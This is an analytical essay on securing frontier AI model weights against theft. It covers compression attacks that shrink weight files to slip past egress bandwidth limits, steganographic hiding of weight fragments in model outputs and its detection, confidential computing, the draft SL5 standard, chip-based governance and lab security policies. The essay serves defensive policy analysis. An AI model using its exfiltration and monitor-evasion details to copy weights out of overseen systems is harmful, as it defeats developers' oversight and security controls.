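Closed developers rarely publish the size of their files, so an open-weight model has to serve as the example. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives 2.8 trillion parameters, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a format that stores them at four bits each. With eight bits to a byte, the file takes up about

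2.8 × 10¹² × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. At one gigabyte a second, a modest speed for a data centre, the whole file leaves in about 23 minutes. At one gigabyte a day, it takes 1,400 days, or nearly four years. A security team could easily miss a theft that lasts 23 minutes, but it has many chances to catch one that lasts for years.

A developer can tolerate a slow connection because text is tiny compared with the weight file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that a typical user receives about ten pages of text a day, or 30 kilobytes. One gigabyte a day is therefore enough for about 33,000 users, but a product with 100 million users would need three terabytes a day, more than twice the size of the file. Video takes up far more space than text, at more than a gigabyte per half hour. Brown and colleagues suggest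 producing images and sound on separate servers, so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the weights.

Some developers already limit outbound data. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and they let security staff block suspicious traffic. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic designed this set of protections mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. It expects eventually to set limits so low that even an attacker who controlled much of its network would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed.

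### What compression does to the sum

Brown and colleagues found that a thief could shrink the file much further than developers normally do. A developer needs a compressed model that runs well immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training.

They tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, normally stored at 16 bits each. After they compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it, it scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 56.5%. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, so a shortage of chips would hardly stop a thief. A model with seven billion parameters lost more, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The most alarming figure, 0.1 bits per parameter, comes from a model with 70 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues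 showed that compressing it that far changed its weights little, but did not fully test whether the model still worked.

They also estimate a thief's chance of escaping detection. If the defender has the same probability p of noticing the theft each day, the chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is (1 − p)ᵀ. They assume p is 0.1%, but say the value depends heavily on the situation. The table applies the formula to a model of Kimi K3's size and a limit of one gigabyte a day.

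| Bits per parameter | File size | Time to leave | Success if p = 0.1% | Success if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 3.8 years | 25% | About one in a million |
| 1.15 | 403 gigabytes | 13 months | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 35 gigabytes | 5 weeks | 97% | 70% |

The defender can respond to compression by lowering the limit. Against the smallest file, a limit of 25 megabytes a day would restore the original 3.8 years but leave room for only about 800 users' text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the legitimate traffic, which would partly solve this problem. Text compresses much better than weights do, so the limit could then be tightened further. The paper also proposes that the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply.

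A limit can work by delaying theft. Open-weight models are only about three months behind, so a thief who needed 13 months to copy a model would usually do better to wait and download a newer one for free, unless the stolen model had a dangerous ability that the free ones still lacked.

### Defences tested so far

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that alter the weights. They first retrained a small model to make its weights harder to compress, but 100 million tokens of training increased the difficulty by only 3–10%.

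Brown and colleagues then tried changing the model's weights at regular intervals without changing its behaviour, so that pieces copied at different times would not fit together. The changes take little compute, but so did undoing them for a single layer. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder.

The third defence, a forensic watermark, worked best. It is a hidden signature in the weights that records where and when a particular copy was in use. Adding one to a single layer took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, and Brown and colleagues could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, they used about 800 times as much training to repair the small compressed model, and they did not test the watermark against deliberate removal.

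A watermark can help a developer find the source of a leak and give a government evidence for sanctions, but it does not prevent theft. It is also useful only if somebody can examine the stolen weights, which is easy if the thief posts them online, as happened with LLaMA, but difficult if an intelligence service keeps them on its own servers.

A popular product sends out so much text that a thief could try to hide pieces of the file in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tests a way to check for this. A language model picks its words partly at random, but a computer generates the random numbers from a known starting value, so a separate, isolated server can recompute what the model should have written. Small rounding differences between machines cause some harmless mismatches, so the server estimates how likely each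 word would be if nobody had interfered.

On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the normal amount. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, so the result still needs to be confirmed at full scale.

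### Protecting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or crossing a network. To run the model, though, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and anyone who controls that computer can then read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the data only inside a protected area of the hardware. The machine's operator does not have the keys, so even an administrator or a compromised operating system can access only encrypted data.

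Remote attestation also lets the owner of the weights verify from a distance that the protected area is genuine. When the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The owner checks the signature and the fingerprint, and sends the decryption key for the weights only if both are correct.

Confidential computing is already on sale. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. It slowed inference by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% when they did not. It slowed training by 10–13%, because chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data, and the hardware has to encrypt all of it.

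These figures come from a vendor, Confidential.ai, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed without testing whether the protection could withstand an attack. Their test ran the technology on eight chips in one server, so the statement in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that it does not yet work across several chips is out of date. But a frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

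Current chips have more serious security gaps. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that attestation must therefore be judged together with where the chip runs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues add that the industry has no common attestation standard and that a large gap remains between demonstrations and working products.

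The proposed secure weight module would replace this arrangement with a single sealed device that can do little except run the model. Gekker and colleagues think the complete device is several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop an enclosure that resists tampering by a state.

### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed plan for stopping a top-priority state operation is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as version 0.1 in March. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

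The design starts with an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. The developer would train its most sensitive models there and use them for its own research. A public chatbot could not run on such a network. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly thinking of a company close to automating AI research, whose best model might be more valuable for internal use than for sale.

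Inside this network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few programs that need direct access to them. Each enclave sits in a single facility and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so the limit holds even if an attacker takes over the software. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure for this limit.

The AI chips would have to protect weights even from the server that houses the chips. They would need to control access to their own memory, encrypt traffic between chips, reject unsigned code and detect tampering. No current commercial chip does all of this. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so developers would have to negotiate for them while the chips are still being designed.

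Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting for staff. The company would recheck people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where it would also interview them and their references. Only people at the highest level could enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and ask whether companies need the government's help. It is also unclear whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

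Parts of this design have reached the prototype stage. Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 that it had built trial environments to see how its main work would run under extreme security, and that it had explored which of its slowest-to-change systems an air gap would affect. No developer has announced that it trains frontier models this way.

### Can training still span several sites?

The open question that matters most for compute is whether a developer could still train one model across several sites. Sites sharing a training run must keep exchanging model updates, which can be about as large as the weights. The draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

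*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same constraint as a way to prevent distributed training. It suggests that making each exchange take ten hours might be enough to discourage it. For a 1.4-terabyte update, that means limiting the connection to about 39 megabytes a second. A limit of one gigabyte a day is more than 3,000 times slower, so it would make ordinary distributed training infeasible.

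Thiergart and colleagues accept that their draft may make distributed training infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, in which separate sites do reinforcement learning and exchange disks once a day. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state to allow a looser rule.

If the rule stands, a developer could use only as many chips for one model as a single site can house and power. It would give up some of its advantage in compute to protect the weights, which would hurt it more if its lead depends mainly on having more chips than its rivals.

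### Using the same hardware to govern chips

Hardware that proves to the owner of the weights what a chip is running could also prove other things to a government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design behind the rule-enforcing chips that Aarne and Petrie describe. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee" processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

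Besides keeping weights on approved devices, the guarantee processor could enforce an export control by disabling the chip unless it was near a trusted landmark, which would make smuggled chips useless. It could also stop a large training run when a licence expired, or certify that training a model had used less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing how the developer trained it. Either the chip's owner or one or more governments could set the rules and change them through regular updates.

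However, the two uses face different attackers. A developer protecting its weights usually controls the building, so guards and locked doors can partly compensate for a chip that does not resist physical attack. When a government uses the hardware to restrict a chip abroad, the possible attacker owns the chip and can work on it in private for months. Weakness to physical attack would therefore be a much more serious problem for an export control than for a well-guarded developer.

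Petrie and colleagues expect strong versions to take several years and suggest starting with simpler ones. A modified network card could perform the guarantee processor's function for a whole server, with seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. They hope companies will fund much of this early work to protect their own models. The mechanism would not control chips that lack it. No processor can detect whether a user searching for a software flaw intends to repair or exploit it.

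### What a researcher remembers

These defences do very little to protect algorithmic insights. A kilobyte of notes would cross a connection limited to one gigabyte a day in less than a tenth of a second, and an employee who remembers the idea does not need the connection. Thiergart and colleagues include research know-how among the assets to protect, but much of the research in their design takes place outside the weight enclaves. To keep employees from passing on what they remember, the design relies on vetting, confidentiality agreements, advance notice of travel and, for the few people with the most access, restrictions on later jobs.

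## How research and policy agendas changed from 2023 to 2026

In October 2022, the United States restricted chip exports and left AI companies to handle their own security, a policy that fell far short of separate networks for weights and vetting for researchers. Over the next four years, companies, officials and researchers added protection for weights, and later for insights, to their plans. Only some of them argued that chip controls would fail without such protection.

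### 2023: weights without chips

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights. The companies promised to treat these weights as core intellectual property and to give access only to staff who needed it. None of the commitments concerned chip exports. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company had also advocated for the commitments.

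Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which came out four days later, calls for security far above normal commercial standards. It covers the weights and, in passing, the research behind them, so protecting research insights was on the agenda from the start. Its main proposal is two-party control, under which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access has to give a colleague a reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic also wanted the government to require such practices from the AI companies and cloud providers it buys from. Many frontier developers use the same cloud providers, so a purchasing rule would reach much of the industry without a new law. The paper cites theft, misuse and national security as reasons for these measures. It does not mention chip controls, which were then nine months old.

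RAND published an interim version of its report on securing model weights later that year. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that the research identified about 40 ways to attack model weights. The lead author, Sella Nevo, directs a RAND centre that works on biological threats and emerging technologies. Another author, RAND's president Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security at the White House until 2022. In October, OpenAI said it shared its unreleased weights only with Microsoft, and described its safeguards in almost the same words as the White House commitment.

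President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used training compute to identify the models whose weights mattered most. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government who owned and held the weights and how it protected them. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for such a run would cost at least $100 million. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a weapon. Biden did not claim in the order that a leak of weights would undo the chip controls. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

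### 2024: an argument for pairing them

Sastry and colleagues made that connection in February 2024. They considered compute the best input to govern as long as advanced capabilities take a lot of it, it is expensive, and using it requires a large data centre. All three conditions are slowly weakening. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, better chips reduce the price of each operation, and new training methods might let a developer spread a run over several smaller sites. They suggested that chip controls may therefore affect when capabilities spread more than whether they do, and that society should use the delay to build defences.

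Sastry and colleagues base their case for security on a flaw in the comparison between chips and uranium. A country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain and enrich the uranium, and past cases suggest that the design is often not enough. Training a model corresponds to enriching the uranium, so weights are more like the enriched material, except that anyone can copy them. If the weights became public, a person with moderate expertise could skip training, which is the step that chip controls make difficult. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments need strong cybersecurity and rules that are in place before a damaging release. They also mention an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

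Other work that year listed chips and weights without connecting them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, includes questions about preventing model theft and making hardware resist tampering, but puts them under separate headings for models and compute. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), discusses nine safety practices that regulators might require, one of which includes securing weights. The British government had used the same nine headings in October 2023. Such lists helped make weight security a normal item in proposals for AI regulation, but they don't address how weight security affects chip controls.

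Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, argued that protecting research insights was more urgent than protecting weights. Researchers were already inventing the methods for the next generations of models, while the models most worth stealing did not yet exist. Companies still had to start preparing strong security for weights, because it would take years to build. Aschenbrenner thought leaked insights were the most likely way for China to stay competitive, since they could offset the American advantage in chips, so he saw secrecy mainly as a way to preserve a lead in compute.

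### 2025: three different purposes

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a narrower purpose for information security, which was to keep chips, weights and research ideas from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments control the ingredients and recipes for weapons of mass destruction. Their confidence in chips is based partly on a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their benchmark performance. This correlation is good evidence that more compute produces better models, but not that a fixed limit on chips will remain effective as methods improve.

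They consider security against a superpower implausible. Closing every route a spy could use could take years and would drive away foreign talent, including the Chinese nationals who, they write, make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for stopping well-funded terrorists and insiders who might publish weights out of conviction. In their view, publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use it for a bioweapon. Weight security with this narrower goal would do little to preserve an American lead over China.

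In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for preserving the option of stopping frontier AI development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks AI development on its current course will probably cause human extinction. Their May 2025 agenda lists about 400 research questions, many of them about an "off switch", meaning the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development. Governments would operate it largely by monitoring and restricting chips, so the agenda depends heavily on compute remaining scarce and necessary for that development.

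Barnett and Scher warn that this is "not guaranteed in the future". The main threats to compute governance they name include theft of weights, better algorithms, open models, training spread over many sites and new chip suppliers. They put a star next to security for algorithmic secrets but not security for weights, and think the former is probably more neglected. Algorithmic secrets can let others train powerful models with fewer chips, so protecting them helps keep the compute requirement high. They also ask how to discourage research on efficiency. During a long halt, years of private research could widen the gap between the best methods and public knowledge, which would make it harder for a group with hidden chips to catch up.

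This is the most explicit argument in any of these agendas that chip controls depend on secrecy. Barnett and Scher also consider that, if the controls fail anyway, governments might concentrate on guarding secrets and keeping track of the people who know them. They mention as a precedent the effort to give former Soviet scientists reasons not to work on nuclear technology.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including location checks on advanced chips. It separately directed agencies to help AI companies protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. Its proposal for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states was for military and intelligence work. The plan also encouraged American developers to release open-weight models. A government can reasonably deny a rival the chips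 for the next frontier model while its own companies release weaker ones, but such a policy does not base chip controls on keeping weights secret.

### 2026: more secrecy, or better hardware

By October 2025, RAND had moved on to how the government and developers could strengthen the industry's security in practice. The draft SL5 standard, the ranking of security projects, and the study of insights followed in 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who wrote the study of insights, are concerned that leaks could erode a technological lead and make dangerous capabilities easier to acquire.

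Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, takes nearly the opposite position in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposing to let weights circulate and build the rules into the chips that run them.

| Agenda | Chip controls | Weights | Insights | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Not covered | Protect as intellectual property | Not covered separately | No stated order |
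| Anthropic, 2023 | Not covered | Protect from theft and misuse | Protect the research too | Two-party control |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Compute thresholds for reporting | Report how they are protected | A programme against theft of intellectual property | No single priority |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Best lever, but weakening | Secure them, since a release bypasses training | Secrecy slows rivals | Compute |
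| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A lead worth protecting | Prepare for attacks by states | Protect at once | Insights |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Keep chips from rogue actors | Stop terrorists and insiders | Same as for weights | Deterrence between states |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Useful, perhaps not for long | Stop top state attackers | Starred as more neglected | An off switch |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Enforce more strictly | Encourage open weights | Help companies protect innovations | American leadership |
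| Gomes, 2026 | Build rules into chips | Let them circulate | Not a main concern | Rules in hardware |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Not the subject | Build on existing levels | Five new levels | Insights |

Only Sastry and colleagues, Aschenbrenner, and Barnett and Scher clearly argue that leaked model weights would defeat chip controls. Most of the others give different reasons for weight security or list it without giving a reason.

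### Did weaker chip controls cause the change?

Efforts to keep model weights secret began before chip controls weakened, so they did not begin as a way to make up for weaker controls. When the companies made their commitments at the White House, the controls were nine months old, and the release of DeepSeek's R1, which led many people to doubt the controls, was still 18 months away. LLaMA's weights had leaked only four months before the commitments.

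An interest in weight security is just as consistent with confidence in chip controls as with doubts about them. Even if the controls had worked perfectly from the start, a terrorist group could still have rented the few dozen chips needed to run a stolen model, so the danger of misuse would have been the same. A developer would still have wanted to keep its model from American competitors, who could buy all the chips they could afford. And a rival state would have gained more from stealing weights, because strict controls would have made it wait longer to train an equivalent model.

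Insights, by contrast, are of little direct use to a state that cannot get chips to train with, so if the controls had worked perfectly, a government would have had less reason to worry about China stealing insights. Falling compute requirements could therefore help explain why insights rose on the agenda between 2024 and 2026. Aschenbrenner reasons this way, as do Barnett and Scher. The summary of the 2026 RAND study also opens by saying that compute requirements halve every eight months, but it uses the figure to show how valuable insights are, not to show that chip controls are failing.

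But the timing has another good explanation. Published methods don't need protection, so security for insights became important only once developers began keeping them secret. Sastry and colleagues contrast GPT-2, whose development OpenAI described fairly openly in 2019, with GPT-4, for which it withheld even the amount of compute used. Barnett and Scher attribute the decline in publishing to commercial interests, which developers would have had even without chip controls.

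The agendas also still include chip controls, which one would not expect if doubts about chips had been the main cause. Hendrycks and colleagues want to track every high-end AI chip, Barnett and Scher list tight export controls among their possible measures, and the Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement. Gomes does take R1 as evidence that export controls are not enough, but concludes that governments should change how they use hardware, and does not ask for more secrecy.

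Most plausibly, misuse, espionage and commercial interests put model weights on the agenda, and falling compute requirements later helped make insights a higher priority. This account relies on the reasons people gave in public, which may not be their only ones. Companies have an obvious interest in describing their trade secrets as a matter of national security, and officials may have known of attempted thefts that they could not mention.

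### The case for returning to hardware

Gomes begins with countries that have almost no advanced chips. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offer graphics processors. The United States and China together have 49 cloud regions with such processors, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Most governments cannot train a frontier model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can run AI that a foreign company cannot switch off.

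Gomes disputes the idea that this divide will close as AI gets cheaper. The price of running a GPT-3.5-level model fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but Gomes argues that a country with cheap access to a foreign company's model still depends on that company, and that the cost of frontier training has not fallen in the same way.

Gomes expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, users will turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI. The evidence for this is thin. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that staff ignore company bans, but the survey covered public services rather than downloaded models. Gomes also cites the more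 than two million public models on the website Hugging Face. But that collection grew while governments left most open-weight models unrestricted, so its growth was not a reaction to restrictions.

Gomes has a better argument about safeguards. Researchers removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's own service for customising models. Keeping weights secret does not prevent this, but it lets OpenAI screen training examples, watch for suspicious accounts and withdraw the service. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

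The alternative is to attach rules to chips, using tamper-resistant designs such as those of Petrie and colleagues. Gomes proposes three rules to begin with:

1. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models would run only as approved copies on verified hardware, so that nobody could secretly clone them.
3. Chips would check in periodically with an oversight body, and a chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its capabilities.

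An international organisation comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency would supervise the system. Manufacturers could sell to more countries in return for building in the controls. A government would then worry less about which country a chip goes to, because the controls would still apply there.

Old chips are a serious problem for this plan. Gomes compares replacing them to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer while old equipment stayed in use for years. Every replacement helps the ozone layer because the damage depends on total emissions, but a group that wants to run one dangerous model can do so with only a few dozen old chips. The comparison works better for training frontier models or running millions of copies, where the share of the world's compute that follows the rules matters.

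Small models are also hard to regulate through chip controls. Gomes notes that people already run compressed models on consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving such hardware unregulated, partly to protect privacy. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. Governments would have to extend the rules to ordinary computers or accept that the rules will not cover small models.

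The rule about approved copies also conflicts with open weights in their current form. A developer could publish an encrypted file that only approved chips can decrypt, but users would have much less freedom than with today's open models. If someone extracted the decrypted weights from a single chip, anybody could run them on hardware without the controls. This version of hardware governance would therefore still depend on keeping weights secret, and any approved chip in the world could be the source of a leak.

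Asad and Grunseid's test showed that confidential computing can run inference on Nvidia's graphics processors with little loss of speed. Gomes's earlier paper is too pessimistic in describing the technique as mostly limited to ordinary processors. The paper cites tests in which graphics processors were on average 12 times faster than ordinary ones.

Getting the plan adopted may be harder than engineering it. A few companies, chiefly Nvidia and TSMC, would have to cooperate, and buyers would have to want their chips enough to accept the conditions. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions encourage China to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeds, the offer of better chips in exchange for oversight will be worth much less.

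### Secrecy and international visibility

Barnett and Scher raise a different objection. They argue that good security at AI companies might make the world more dangerous by hiding what the companies are doing. The problem is worst if states rely on threats of sabotage to restrain each other, an arrangement Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that seemed close to dominating the others with AI could expect them to corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or even bomb its data centres.

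For this threat to work, rivals must notice a forbidden project and stop it before it succeeds:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to advance secretly beyond the level others will tolerate. Suppose it is six months, and rivals need two months to detect the project and one more to respond. They have three months to spare, but would have none if better security raised the detection time to five months.

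Security can lengthen both sides of this inequality. When one country guards its insights, its rival has less to copy and takes longer to break out, but the rival also finds it harder to see what the first country is doing. If both countries improve their security, the balance could become more or less stable, depending on which effect is larger. Chip controls lengthen the rival's breakout time without hiding anyone's data centres, so they are easier to combine with mutual monitoring.

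Barnett and Scher conclude that a balance based on sabotage needs security strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to spy on each other. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and recent estimates put the leading developers at about that level. Hendrycks and colleagues are comfortable with roughly this level of security, and argue that trying to keep out superpowers would increase the risk of escalation.

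Tolerating espionage between states makes it harder to keep model weights from everyone else, because a spy who can observe a project can often copy its insights, and perhaps its weights. If a rival state copies the weights, a terrorist group can try to steal them from either country. If each country has a 5% chance of losing them in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%.

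Agreed inspections could reduce this conflict. Nuclear inspectors have developed "information barriers", which confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement while concealing its design. Sastry and colleagues suggest that AI hardware might similarly report only whether a computation followed the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine code on site and issue only a verdict, though they call the idea speculative. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

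Such inspections could let outsiders check how a country uses its chips without exposing the model weights. This helps explain why Barnett and Scher call for only moderate security under a balance of threats, but ask how developers can reach SL5 under an international halt. Theft would complicate a halt by giving more people a dangerous model to run, and countries with reliable inspections would have less need to spy.

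Secret efficiency gains would still be a problem, because inspectors who count chips cannot see how efficiently a country uses them. Suppose inspectors watch every site with more than 10,000 chips, and a country secretly finds a way to train a forbidden model with a tenth of the compute. A project that used to need 50,000 chips would then need 5,000, and the inspectors would miss it. They could lower the threshold, but only if they knew about the method.

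Inspections also create opportunities for leaks. Sastry and colleagues warn that rivals could learn from reports on a developer's compute use how much it would cost to reproduce a model, and that details of data centres could help an attacker. Whoever collects this information would need strong security too.

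## Security rules for AI labs: company policies and laws

International inspections of AI are still only a proposal. Today, developers mostly follow security rules they wrote themselves, backed by a few laws in the European Union and American states.

### What each company has promised

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each promise stronger security once a model can do something sufficiently dangerous. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

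| Company | Ability that triggers the rule | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing "ASL-3" protections |
| Anthropic | Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same protections; about SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic | Automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up | Research into extreme security; about SL4 recommended for the whole industry |
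| Google | Gives serious help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | "SL2+" |
| Google | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 |
| Google | Can replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |
| OpenAI | "High": significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | A list of required practices |
| OpenAI | "Critical": creates new routes to severe harm | Further safeguards, which also apply during development |

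None of these triggers refers to chips or a lead over China. A company with the best model in the world would not have to give it special protection under its own policy unless the model was dangerous in one of the listed ways.

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The rewritten policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. SL4, the RAND security level meant to stop most state operations, appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

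Anthropic still makes two conditional promises about models that automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match those protections, delaying its own model if necessary. Neither promise covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are at a similar stage and one of them has poor security.

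*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, offers a more forgiving standard. It says that the original aim was to make companies work urgently on protections because falling short would be embarrassing, and that this did not require ironclad commitments. That aim is reasonable, but a company has less embarrassment to fear if it can rewrite a promise before the deadline for meeting it.

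For misuse risks, Google now recommends SL2+ instead of SL2. SL2+ is a level Google defined itself, which adds background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, and tests that imitate well-resourced attackers. Google adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures. It can also accept a lower level if that matches how other companies protect similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

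OpenAI's change is harder to classify. Its original framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), tied security at the high risk level to preventing exfiltration. The 2025 version lists practices such as layered defences, tightly limited access, approval of critical changes by several people, and outside audits. The list is more specific, but a company can carry out every practice on it and still have its weights stolen. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the new version for not stating which attackers OpenAI plans to withstand.

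### Attackers the policies leave out

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers those protections had to stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model. This reasoning makes sense if the thief keeps the model private, but a thief could also publish it, as the person who leaked LLaMA did. An employee working for a rival state is also among the most worrying thieves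 for a government trying to preserve a lead in chips.

An earlier revision shows the same focus on misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its lower security standard because models at that level were not yet dangerous enough. Sixteen months later, it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. Competitors can have reason to copy a model long before it can help anyone build a weapon.

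Much like Anthropic, Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have few resources, so they probably couldn't steal it. Again, this leaves out a capable thief who publishes or sells the file. For models that help with cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might be interested, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks higher security would harm innovation too much.

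Google has a better argument for stopping at SL3 once AI has begun to accelerate AI research. It expects the acceleration to come from models working together inside a company's systems, so a thief with only the weights would get only part of the benefit. If so, a model's benchmark scores overstate how useful its stolen weights would be to a rival.

At the next threshold, where AI can fully replace research teams, Anthropic recommends that the industry be able to protect model weights from top states and from its own most privileged employees, including chief executives. It adds that developers under a credible common safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

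### Security that depends on competitors

All three companies make some of their security conditional on what others do. Google says SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

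There is something to this. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

If one developer makes its model impossible to steal, the chance of at least one theft falls by about a quarter, to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. A company's own security matters far more when it is well ahead of the others, because no equivalent model exists elsewhere to steal.

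A law could solve part of this problem by binding all competitors at once. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI itself now calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems.

### Laws that require protection

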